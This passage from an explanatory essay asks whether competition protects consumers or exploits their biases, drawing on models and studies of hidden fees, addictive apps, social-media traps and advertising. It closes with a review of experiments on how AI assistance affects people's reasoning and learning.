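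Competing lenders don't hold back in this way. Each one attracts naive borrowers with the best promise it can afford, and funds it with what those borrowers later lose. A lender that exploited people less would have to promise less and would lose borrowers to a rival. The depth of exploitation under competition therefore doesn't depend on how easily people learn.

Suppose a borrower who doesn't check loses $8 under competition. Then 80% of borrowers check, at an average cost of $4, and the other 20% lose the $8. The average across all borrowers is $3.20 + $1.60 = $4.80. Under the monopolist, half check at an average cost of $2.50 and half lose $5, for an average of $1.25 + $2.50 = $3.75. Competition has cut the number of victims by more than half, but the average borrower loses $1.05 more to mistakes and checking.

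Monopoly isn't necessarily better for borrowers, because a monopolist also keeps the whole value of a good loan, which competition would pass on to them. In this example, competition leaves borrowers worse off only if the value of a good loan to them exceeds the cost of providing it by less than $1.05. Balzer and Young think competition is more likely to hurt consumers of temptations such as gambling and smoking than consumers of things people use too little, such as gyms and health plans.

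If fewer people are caught, the market may have become more honest, or it may have become so dangerous that most people have learned to defend themselves.

This argument assumes that borrowers know in advance roughly how much they would gain from checking. Balzer and Young defend this assumption as a stand-in for experience, advice or a general awareness of one's own weaknesses. It fits badly with the phone bill, where the customer didn't know the charge had changed. The argument also assumes that effort brings understanding, but in Enke and colleagues' experiments in Nairobi it often didn't.

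### How protection can backfire

Education can do harm even when it teaches people something true. In the hotel example, if 50 of 100 guests are naive and a campaign teaches ten of them to avoid the extras, hotels earn less from extras and raise the room price from $85 to $88. Those ten guests save $17 each, or $170 in total, but the other 90 pay $3 more each, or $270 in total. The net loss of $100 is the effort that the ten guests now spend avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. If the campaign had reached enough people to push the naive share below a third, hotels would have stopped hiding the charge and the waste would have disappeared.

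In Balzer and Young's model, protection can also backfire when a monopoly seller responds by exploiting the remaining naive customers more. The table applies three invented policies to the monopoly lender above. The last column adds the cost of checking to the losses of naive borrowers, averaged over everyone.

| Policy | Depth | Reach | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 50% | $3.75 |
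| Education for people who almost check already | $6.00 | 40% | $3.89 |
| Education that cuts everyone's costs by a fifth | $4.00 | 50% | $3.00 |
| Cooling-off period that rescues one in five | $6.25 | 40% | $3.75 |

The first kind of education lowers the cost of checking to $3.50 for everyone whose cost was between $3.50 and $6. A comparison website used mostly by people who already compare prices might have this effect. To keep those people naive, the lender would now have to take less than $3.50 from each borrower. The lender earns more by letting them check and taking $6 from each of the rest, who find checking too hard. The average loss rises even though no one's checking costs have gone up.

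The second kind reduces the effort of checking in proportion to how hard it is, so it helps most where checking is hardest. The lender shows more restraint, and borrowers are better off. But half of them are still naive, so a survey that counted informed borrowers would make it look as if the programme had achieved nothing.

A cooling-off period lets people cancel a contract for a short time after signing. In this example, one in five of the borrowers who hadn't checked the contract realise their mistake during that time. Borrowers then have less reason to check beforehand, and the lender can take more from those who miss the second chance. The two effects exactly cancel out here, but under other assumptions about profits the policy can help or harm.

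Nudges that help people stick to their own plans can fail for a related reason. A monopolist limits how deeply it exploits naive customers because they are valuable and it wants to keep them naive. If a nudge makes each remaining naive customer less profitable, the monopolist has less reason to hold back. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, the depth of exploitation jumps from about 0.35 to 0.5 once the nudge works on more than about 37% of customers.

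These are possibilities, and nobody has shown how often they occur. Balzer and Young also give conditions under which each policy reliably helps. The danger they describe for education arises when a seller has market power. In their model, depth is fixed when sellers compete fully, so making checking easier can only help consumers.

### StubHub's honest prices

StubHub tried something close to Shapiro's strategy when it began showing full prices in 2014. Dooley (2023), giving StubHub's own account in remarks to the White House, says the company expected full prices to attract customers and force other ticket sites to follow. Most did not, and buyers assumed that StubHub's prices also left out the fees. StubHub lost significant market share and dropped the policy in autumn 2015. Marketplace's *StubHub gets snubbed after publishing full prices* (2015) reports that some professional ticket sellers'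 business on the site had fallen by as much as half.

In an example from the music site Tone Deaf, StubHub listed seats for an AC/DC concert in Los Angeles at $385 with fees included, while its rival Vivid Seats listed them at $278 but charged about $349 after fees. Most of the $107 difference came from how the sites displayed prices, but StubHub was still about $36 more expensive, so even a perfectly informed buyer would have chosen the rival. Sports Business Daily (2015) also mentions an aggressive new group of competitors. StubHub's losses were therefore not all due to its honest pricing.

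The curse of debiasing doesn't quite explain StubHub's failure, because ticket fees were compulsory and buyers who learned about them couldn't avoid them to get a subsidised ticket. StubHub seems to have failed at an earlier step. A full price looks high next to incomplete ones, and buyers who saw StubHub's apparently didn't learn that its rivals' prices were incomplete. Heidhues and colleagues' basic model avoids this problem by letting one firm explain every competitor's charges to every buyer at no cost, an assumption they call unrealistically extreme.

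StubHub had a coordination problem that a rule for all sellers could solve. According to Sacra's *FTC All-In Pricing Reduced StubHub Demand*, American ticket sellers have since 12 May 2025 had to include mandatory fees in the first price they show.

### Do more competitors mean clearer prices?

Many American hotels add a compulsory "resort fee" to the advertised price. Chiles (2017), in *Shrouded Information and Strategic Transparency*, found that a hotel with ten more competitors nearby was one or two percentage points more likely to charge one. Hotels also copied each other. Chains tend to follow similar policies everywhere, so Chiles separated copying from shared local conditions by looking at each chain's fees in other cities. If a chain often charged resort fees elsewhere, the hotels competing with its local branch were more likely to charge them too.

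This supports Akerlof and Shiller more than Shapiro, but the effect of extra competitors is small. Other studies that Chiles reviews found no effect. American mobile phone pricing became neither clearer nor more confusing when a second company entered the market, and sellers in a laboratory experiment chose equally complex prices whether there were two, three or five of them. Many hotels also charge no resort fee. A phishing equilibrium, in which firms take every profitable chance to exploit people, does not by itself explain why similar firms differ in this way.

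Chiles's results also raise a doubt about Gabaix and Laibson's main example. Charges for wireless internet, which guests could avoid, did not become more common with competition, and some evidence suggested they became less common. Hotels may simply be charging more to guests who value the service, with little deception.

The evidence on entry into financial markets is suggestive but indirect. Heidhues and colleagues cite a large German bank that earned €2,560 a year from the average customer's securities trading, or 2.4% of the portfolio, probably far more than the service cost. They argue that so many firms could keep selling expensive funds without explaining the fees only if the funds were worse than the alternatives. This assumes that explaining fees costs a firm little. If it costs a lot, or investors don't listen, firms could also keep hidden charges on decent products.

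### Reviews and experience

A hotel that surprises its guests with a fee may get worse reviews. *Shrouded Prices and Firm Reputation*, Chiles's later article on resort fees, compares booking sites that disclosed the fees differently. Hidden fees lowered travellers' ratings by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

The resulting loss is small. Zhu (2023), in *The Effects of Online Review Ratings*, estimates that one more point on Tripadvisor raises a hotel's revenue by 1.6%. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes and other sites, losing 0.15 points costs 0.24% of revenue, or about 48 cents on a $200 room. A $25 resort fee would easily cover that loss, even if competition forced the hotel to return most of the fee through a lower room price. Reviews may matter more for quality than for fees. Hollenbeck (2017), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain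 Affiliation*, links the spread of online reviews to a fall in the value of belonging to a hotel chain, which suggests travellers rely on reviews where they once relied on brands.

Customers also learn from their own mistakes, and fast learning can rescue the honest hotel. Suppose guests face the $30 extra three times during a stay and must spend $10 of effort each time to avoid it. The naive share that shrouding needs then depends on how soon naive guests learn:

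- If they never learn during the stay, it must exceed one third.
- If they learn after paying twice, it must exceed one half.
- If they learn after paying once, shrouding can't survive at any naive share.

In the last case, naive guests' payments subsidise the room by no more than the $30 of effort that sophisticated guests spend. Gabaix and Laibson report evidence of such learning in banking, where customers pay fewer extra fees the longer they have had an account. Balzer and Young cite a study of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that people often renew. The study found that the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow again, while the rest predicted it correctly on average.

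Customers learn less when each loss is small or easy to miss. In Einav and colleagues' data, people kept paying for subscriptions they no longer valued. Even frequent visitors to StubHub spent more when the site hid its fees. Gabaix and Laibson expect each new charge to start hidden and expensive, then become clearer and cheaper as buyers learn about it. Meanwhile, new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent other charges.

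## Does competition for attention make products better or more addictive?

Most social media, video and game apps are free and earn more from adverts the longer people use them, so their makers compete for users' time, whereas hotels and lenders compete on price. A company can get more of that time by making an app that people are glad to open, or one that they find hard to stop using. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models how a rival affects this choice.

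### Two apps and four hours

In the model, addictiveness is a design choice that makes a service less worth joining but each further minute on it more tempting. Infinite scrolling and loot boxes (random prizes in video games) are possible examples. The effect can come from habit, if past use raises the amount a person needs to feel satisfied. It can also arise without addiction, for instance if an app demands a lot of personal data at sign-up and then uses it to personalise what people see.

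One of the formulas that Ichihashi and Kim use for the value of a service to its user is

value = 1 − e^(−ρ(a − d))

where *a* is the time she spends on it, *d* is its addictiveness and ρ is how quickly she gets her fill. Let ρ be 1 and measure time in hours. A service with d = 1 leaves her worse off than not joining until she has spent an hour on it, and it never becomes as good as one with d = 0.

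Suppose she has four free hours to spend on two apps and no other use for the time. She divides the hours so that the next minute is worth the same on both apps, which happens when *a* − *d* is the same for each. If one company raises *d* to 1 and the other stays at 0, she spends 2.5 hours on the first company's app and 1.5 on the second's.

| | Hours on app A | Hours on app B | Total value to the user |
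|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is addictive | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Only A has d = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Both have d = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.26 |
| Both have d = 1.38 | 2 | 2 | 0.93 |
| A is the only app, with d = 0 | 4 | – | 0.98 |

The half hour that A gains comes entirely from B, which economists call business stealing. B can win it back by becoming equally addictive, but then each company is back to two hours and the user is worse off. If making an app addictive costs anything, both companies have also lost money and would gain by agreeing to limit how addictive their apps are.

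If a company has no rival, the user will join and spend all four hours there at any *d* up to 4, so the company neither gains nor loses by making its product more addictive within that range. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a company in this position chooses what is best for the user, but they show that this assumption is unnecessary if addictiveness costs the company something.

### What stops the race?

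The race ends at d = 1.38 because the user can refuse to join an app. At that level, she gets 0.93 whether she uses both apps or spends all four hours on one. If A raised d to 1.5, she would get 0.86 from using both and 0.93 from using only B, so she would delete A.

She is then slightly worse off with two apps than with one harmless app. A third app would reverse this, bringing her total value to 1.48. The race would stop at about d = 0.65, because someone who has two other apps gives up little by dropping the third. If one company owned all three and kept them harmless, she would get 2.21. So in this example she benefits from the variety but is harmed by the competition for a fixed amount of her time.

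Competition looks better when people have time to spare. Suppose a user has twelve free hours a day, and each hour online reduces her benefit by 0.1 because she could have done something else. She would leave a harmless app after 2.3 hours, so a company without rivals can gain more of her time by making its app more addictive. It does so until d = 6.7, where she spends nine hours a day on the app and gets no net benefit. With a second company in the market, she can switch apps, and the companies stop at about d = 4.8. She then spends all twelve hours online but gets a net benefit of 0.19.

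If a company has no competitors, a limit on use can remove its incentive to make its app addictive. A limit of 2.3 hours a day for every user would do this, and would raise the user's net benefit from 0 to 0.67. If there were several companies, they would still compete for shares of the 2.3 hours unless each app had its own limit. A user who sets a limit only for herself doesn't get this benefit, because companies design for all their users.

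Ichihashi and Kim assume that users are sophisticated. A naive user would join an addictive app anyway, so her choices would not stop the race to make apps more addictive. They also leave out network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, so a user's decision to join in their model doesn't depend on what her friends do.

### Products that people use but wish did not exist

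Friends can make it costly to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users three questions about giving up their accounts for four weeks:

1. How much money would you want for giving up your account while everyone else keeps theirs?
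2. How much would you want if we also asked all the other participating students at your university to give up theirs?
3. Would you want all participating students, including you, to give up their accounts, and how much would you pay or need to receive for that?

The students had a reason to answer honestly. For the first question, a computer would draw an amount for one randomly chosen student at each university. If that student had agreed to quit for less than this amount, they would quit and receive it, so asking for more than they wanted could only lose them a good offer. The other two questions had similar rules but would count only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university.

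| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Quitting when others have been asked to | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the measure in the first row, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to get rid of the app for everyone. Taking the answers at face value, the average student who uses TikTok is $24 worse off than if nobody had it, but she would be $79 worse off ($55 + $24) if she were the only one without it, so she keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

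*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram and TikTok users who wished the app did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. This was the main reason for 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. People without accounts were even keener to get rid of the apps, and 83% of those without a TikTok account would have paid something to get rid of it.

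The dollar amounts are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in this part of it, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. When TikTok users were asked the same question directly about TikTok, 33% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 60% when their preference was measured by payments.

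Fear of missing out can't be the only reason students value TikTok, because the second row shows they still want $39 to leave when most of their classmates may be leaving too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy having what others lack. The format of the third question may also have lowered the answers. When the researchers asked other students about map apps, which hardly anybody uses out of social pressure, the value also fell between the first and third questions. But it stayed well above zero, and only 5% would have preferred a world without map apps, so the format does not explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

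Such a trap can catch people with perfect foresight and self-control, so it isn't exploitation of a bias. But it does weaken the limit in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where users leave once a service makes them worse off. The average TikTok user here was already worse off and would still have had to be paid another $55 to leave.

A company can also keep users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of TikTok hiding comments, and X hiding full threads, from people without accounts. They doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would help by itself, since a student who fears missing out on one popular app may end up using three.

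### Adverts that people learn to ignore

Companies also have reasons of their own to hold back. A search engine that shows too many poor adverts teaches people to stop looking at them, and an ordinary A/B test ends before this shows up. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- With two adverts on the page, each gets a click in 3% of searches, which makes 6 clicks per 100 searches.
- With four adverts, each gets a click in 2% of searches, which makes 8. A two-week test picks this version.
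- After three months, people have learned to skip the adverts and click 30% less often. The page with four adverts now gets 5.6 clicks per 100 searches.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe their method for measuring this learning. One group of users sees a changed set of adverts, typically for about three months, while another group sees the usual ones. Both groups then see the same adverts, so any difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. The researchers can also track the learning as it happens by comparing the first group with users who see the changed adverts for only a day.

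*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people became more willing to click on adverts after seeing or clicking good ones, and less willing after bad ones. Quality was measured by how relevant the advert was and how good the page behind it was. In 2011 Google changed its advert auction to take account of an advert's long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper says the cut was good for both users and the business, and that the belief that more adverts mean more money is misguided in the long run.

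This is a good example of a company discovering that a design that won short tests was bad for everyone. However, the account is Google's own and gives no revenue figures. The method also detects only harm that changes people's later clicks, so it misses bad products that buyers never recognise as bad. And a company will care about what its users learn only if it expects them to come back, as Google does.

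Adverts seem to have little effect on how much time people spend on social media. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users, some of whom received a browser extension that hid most adverts. These users saw 82% fewer adverts for six weeks but spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the effect had not grown after nineteen weeks. A much longer experiment, which Brynjolfsson (2025) describes in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, kept adverts out of the news feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for nine years. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the response was similarly weak. Both results suggest that showing 10% more adverts would reduce the time people spend on Facebook by less than 1%. Facebook users may still learn to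 ignore adverts, as Google's users did, but few leave because of them.

### Fewer notifications, more use

Companies face a similar choice with notifications. Each one brings some people back to the app that day, but too many pointless ones may lead them to ignore the app or turn notifications off. In a year-long experiment, Facebook's analysts sent some users only a few notifications. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), these users' time on Facebook fell at first but gradually recovered, and after a year they were using it more than people who received the usual number. If the analysts had stopped the test early, they would have concluded that sending fewer notifications was bad for business.

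Instagram has made similar changes. Meta (2022) describes software that estimates how much difference a notification will make, instead of how likely the user is to click on it. Somebody who opens Instagram twenty times a day will probably click on a notification, but would have opened the app anyway. Instagram sent far fewer notifications this way without losing engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system, which avoids repetitive notifications, reduced the daily number again and raised the share that people clicked on.

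*Analytics at Meta* reports that the Facebook users who received fewer notifications were also more satisfied, which is evidence that respecting people's attention can benefit a company. For the Instagram changes, Meta cites engagement and clicks, which would also rise if a change increased use that people regretted. Choosing notifications by how much they change people's behaviour also has a drawback, because the notifications then go mainly to people who would otherwise have stayed away, including some who were trying to stay away.

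### Could a better recommender win users?

If people could switch recommender systems easily, one that served them well might spread. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates this with 1,000 users in a network. Each user either cooperates with their contacts or cheats them. Users unhappy with a contact who cheats can ask a recommender for a new contact. They also sometimes copy the behaviour or the recommender of a contact who is doing better.

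Engagement here means the number of requests for new contacts. Only people with bad contacts make requests, so a recommender that suggests good contacts receives fewer requests, just as a dating app loses customers when they marry. Carvalho compared an "aligned" recommender, which suggests only cooperators, with one meant to represent a system that maximises engagement.

The aligned recommender started with 10% of users, and the engagement recommender with 90%. The aligned one ended with about 56%, averaged over 30 runs. Of all users, 47% cooperated, compared with 6% when everybody used the engagement recommender. When the engagement recommender started with 10% of users and the rest found new contacts through their existing ones, it ended with fewer than 8%.

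This shows how competition might help, but the contest was rather easy to win. Carvalho could not train recommenders for such a large network, so the "engagement" recommender suggested people at random. It did not target users' weaknesses, and it could not keep users by making it hard to leave. The simulated users also copied whoever was actually better off, whereas people choosing an app mostly see how much their friends use it. Carvalho warns that a trained recommender might benefit people until most had joined, then exploit them.

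### What rivals did when TikTok grew

TikTok's growth is a clear example of competition for attention. It entered the American market in 2018 and quickly took up a lot of people's time, which forced Meta to transform its apps and invest heavily in Reels, its own short videos, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. The case concerned Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's 2025 ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, that the wall between social networking and social media had broken down.

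Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends, according to SpaceDaily's report on the ruling in the FTC's case against Meta. Tech Policy Press's *Key excerpts: Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram, WhatsApp deals* describes how people used to post updates for all their friends, but now scroll through videos that software recommends and send the ones they like in private messages. The judge called the similarity between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube "striking".

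Competition clearly changed the product, and rivals copied the winning format. It is much harder to say whether they made it better or more addictive. Perhaps people prefer good videos by strangers to dull posts by acquaintances. But a more addictive format would also have taken time from Facebook, so we can't tell the two apart from the hours people spend. The court didn't need to find out whether users were better off to decide whether Meta was a monopoly. Recommendation software was also improving during these years, so some of the change might have happened without TikTok.

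In the ruling, the judge found no consistent pattern of more adverts where friends' posts are most common. One might expect that pattern if Meta could take advantage of people who have nowhere else to share things with friends. Stories, the Facebook feature with the largest share of friends' posts, had fewer adverts than the main feed.

In India, by contrast, Instagram and YouTube lost their leading rival when the government banned TikTok. Instagram brought out Reels in August 2020, and India was the first country where Reels had its own tab in the app, according to TIME's *What happened when India banned TikTok*. Most of the Indian alternatives to TikTok closed, and their audiences moved to Reels and YouTube's Shorts. Losing TikTok therefore did not bring back the older kind of feed. But Instagram and YouTube were still competing with each other in India and with TikTok elsewhere, so this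 is weak evidence of what a company without rivals would do.

Researchers at Columbia Business School used a temporary TikTok outage to study how losing a rival affects advertising prices on Facebook and Instagram, but the outage was too short for companies to redesign their apps. No study seems to have measured how much more or less addictive a company made its product because a rival arrived or left. Researchers would first need a way to measure addictiveness separately from time spent, and Ichihashi and Kim leave open which features of real apps correspond to addictiveness in their model. The claim that competition makes apps more addictive still rests mainly on that model, and the causal evidence that competition makes apps better is no stronger.

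### Paying with money instead of time

A company that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra when people stay longer. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, such companies therefore make their services as good as possible, with no addictiveness. Users are not necessarily better off, because they have to pay the fee.

To a user with four free hours, two harmless apps are worth 1.73 together and one is worth 0.98. Each company can charge the difference, 0.75, because its app adds that much for someone who has the other. She pays 1.50 in total and keeps about 0.23, whereas the free, addictive apps left her with 0.93. The free apps leave her better off because an addictive app makes extra hours more valuable. A user who deletes one can enjoy the freed time on the other, so each company has to offer her more to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services are better for users whenever there are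 at least two companies and total time is fixed. A single company that charged a fee would take the whole benefit.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by combining their Facebook experiment with an economic model of different ways to fund the platform. In the simulation, adverts earned Facebook about the same profit as a subscription and left users better off, because people respond much more strongly to a price in money than to adverts. When the simulated users could choose between adverts and a fee, about 17% chose to pay, and the overall results hardly changed.

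The experiment also tested the effect of matching adverts to people. For some users, the extension replaced their adverts with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. These users clicked on fewer adverts and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook, apparently because poorly matched adverts make the whole feed less appealing. Neither this change nor hiding adverts affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

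Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that the dominance of advertising does not seem to reflect exploitation of consumers. Their simulation holds content quality constant, so it supports this conclusion only for the adverts themselves. The main worry about advertising is that it encourages companies to choose worse content that keeps people scrolling, and the researchers note that other work, including their own, has linked advertising to toxic posts. Users may also tolerate adverts partly by mistake, because few add up the minutes they spend looking at them, whereas they notice a fee of $10 a month.

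Real subscriptions also differ from the flat fee in the model. Subscribers decide every month whether to renew, and heavy users are probably more likely to renew, so the company still has some reason to hold their attention. The companion apps that showed users messages pleading with them not to leave earned part of their revenue from subscriptions.

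## Are people reasoning less as a result?

The worry that modern products make people reason less combines three claims that each need different evidence. One example is a driver who relies on satellite navigation.

- She thinks less about today's route, because the software picks it. To test a claim like this, researchers can give a product to some people and not others, then compare how they handle the same task.
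- After some years, she can't find her way without it. Testing this means taking the product away and comparing her with similar people who never had it, preferably long after the novelty has worn off.
- Competition between software makers caused either change. Testing this means finding markets where competition differed for reasons unrelated to the users, then tracking both the products and the people.

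Someone who uses a navigation app might never think about routes and still be able to get home when her phone's battery dies. Evidence that people reason less is therefore not necessarily evidence that they have become less able to reason.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot on each question. Hidden instructions made it answer a random selection of the questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a confident explanation.

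In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than those without it. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

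In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers, including on questions where people ignored the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
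| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure makes the damage look worse than it was, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often give without help. Many who accepted them would have been wrong anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points in the first experiment. If it affected only the 53% of questions on which people asked for help, they gave about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 times they asked (14.3/0.53).

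The chatbot also helped people on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. If it is right on a share *a* of the questions, then

accuracy with the chatbot = 31.5 + 39.5a

which is above the 45.8% that people managed alone once *a* exceeds 36%. An ordinary chatbot, without hidden instructions to make mistakes, should easily do better than that on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best thing to do.

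Financial rewards and feedback made people reject wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%. They also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so by the same calculation, the chatbot had to be right 53% of the time to break even, up from 31%. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell which had more effect.

These experiments are good evidence that people check a chatbot's answers too little when it is unreliable, but weaker evidence about how much people think, because they mostly measure the answers people give. Someone may have worked through a puzzle, made a common mistake, and then taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation.

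### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. One group started the block immediately, while the other used their phones as normal for two weeks before starting it.

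In the group that started at once, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Both groups improved on a computer task that measures sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues say the improvement was about as large as the decline over ten years of ageing. It was 0.23 standard deviations of the change in scores from one test to the next. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 59% of people would have improved, compared with 50% if the block had done nothing.

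Only a quarter of the volunteers kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, so a complete block might have a larger effect. But people knew when they were disconnected, and those hoping to benefit may have tried harder on the test. The volunteers also slept more, exercised more and spent more time with other people, any of which could have helped.

A very attentive person can still reason badly, for example by answering that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. The experiment blocked maps and email along with social media, so it also doesn't show whether products tuned for engagement were responsible.

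Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a narrower test before the 2018 American elections, paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left ended up with less polarised political views but knew less about the news. It is hard to say whether leaving made them better or worse at thinking about politics.

### What happens when the AI is taken away?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let some people use a chatbot while working on a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Other people worked alone throughout. The table shows results for the last three problems.

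| | Correct: had AI | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

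In the second experiment, most people with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those people got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it got 89%, while people who never had it got 77%, although both groups had done the problems themselves. Perhaps the keenest people chose not to use the chatbot. If so, existing differences between the people who wanted answers and those who wanted hints may also explain some of the gap in their scores.

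A randomised experiment with different versions of a tool avoids this problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice than students without access, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. A version designed as a tutor did less harm, so the product's design matters as well as the student's attitude.

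Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

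Other experiments found no harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and the advantage lasted at least a week. According to a review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the gains went mainly to students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), earlier AI use did no detectable harm once people lost access, and less educated participants did slightly better. However, participants answered questions about a task they had just finished with AI, which is easier than solving a new one.

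AI can help people learn when it explains things, but it seems to hurt their learning when it does the work for them. Most of these experiments tested people within minutes, so they provide little evidence about lasting skill.

### Does the loss last?

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths learning program, to compare two kinds of problem. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but they have to solve graph problems by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no change. In placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

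On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would have had a 70% chance of answering correctly, that means a 64% chance. The data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

A decline in students' reading over these years could also explain the results, since it would have hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that performance on word problems rose in unsupervised tests, which is hard to explain without AI. But AI could have hidden a decline in reading there, so the two explanations could both be true.

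*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found much larger effects among 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. It compared students who started using AI with those who never did. After six months of use, homework marks had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. University entrance marks fell by 18%, though the full effect took about two years to appear. About four fifths of AI users did their homework so quickly and so well that they had probably handed it over to the AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got exam marks similar to theirs.

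The drop in monthly exam marks was 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large. On a bell curve, a drop that size would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 8%. Strömberg and colleagues point out that students' marks differ less when averaged over many subjects, and that the drop is about half as large compared with the spread in a single subject. That would still put the student in the bottom quarter.

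I would be surprised if AI caused all of this.

Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some who took it up may already have been losing interest in school. The dates they started using it also come from their own reports in June 2025. The estimated loss from five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

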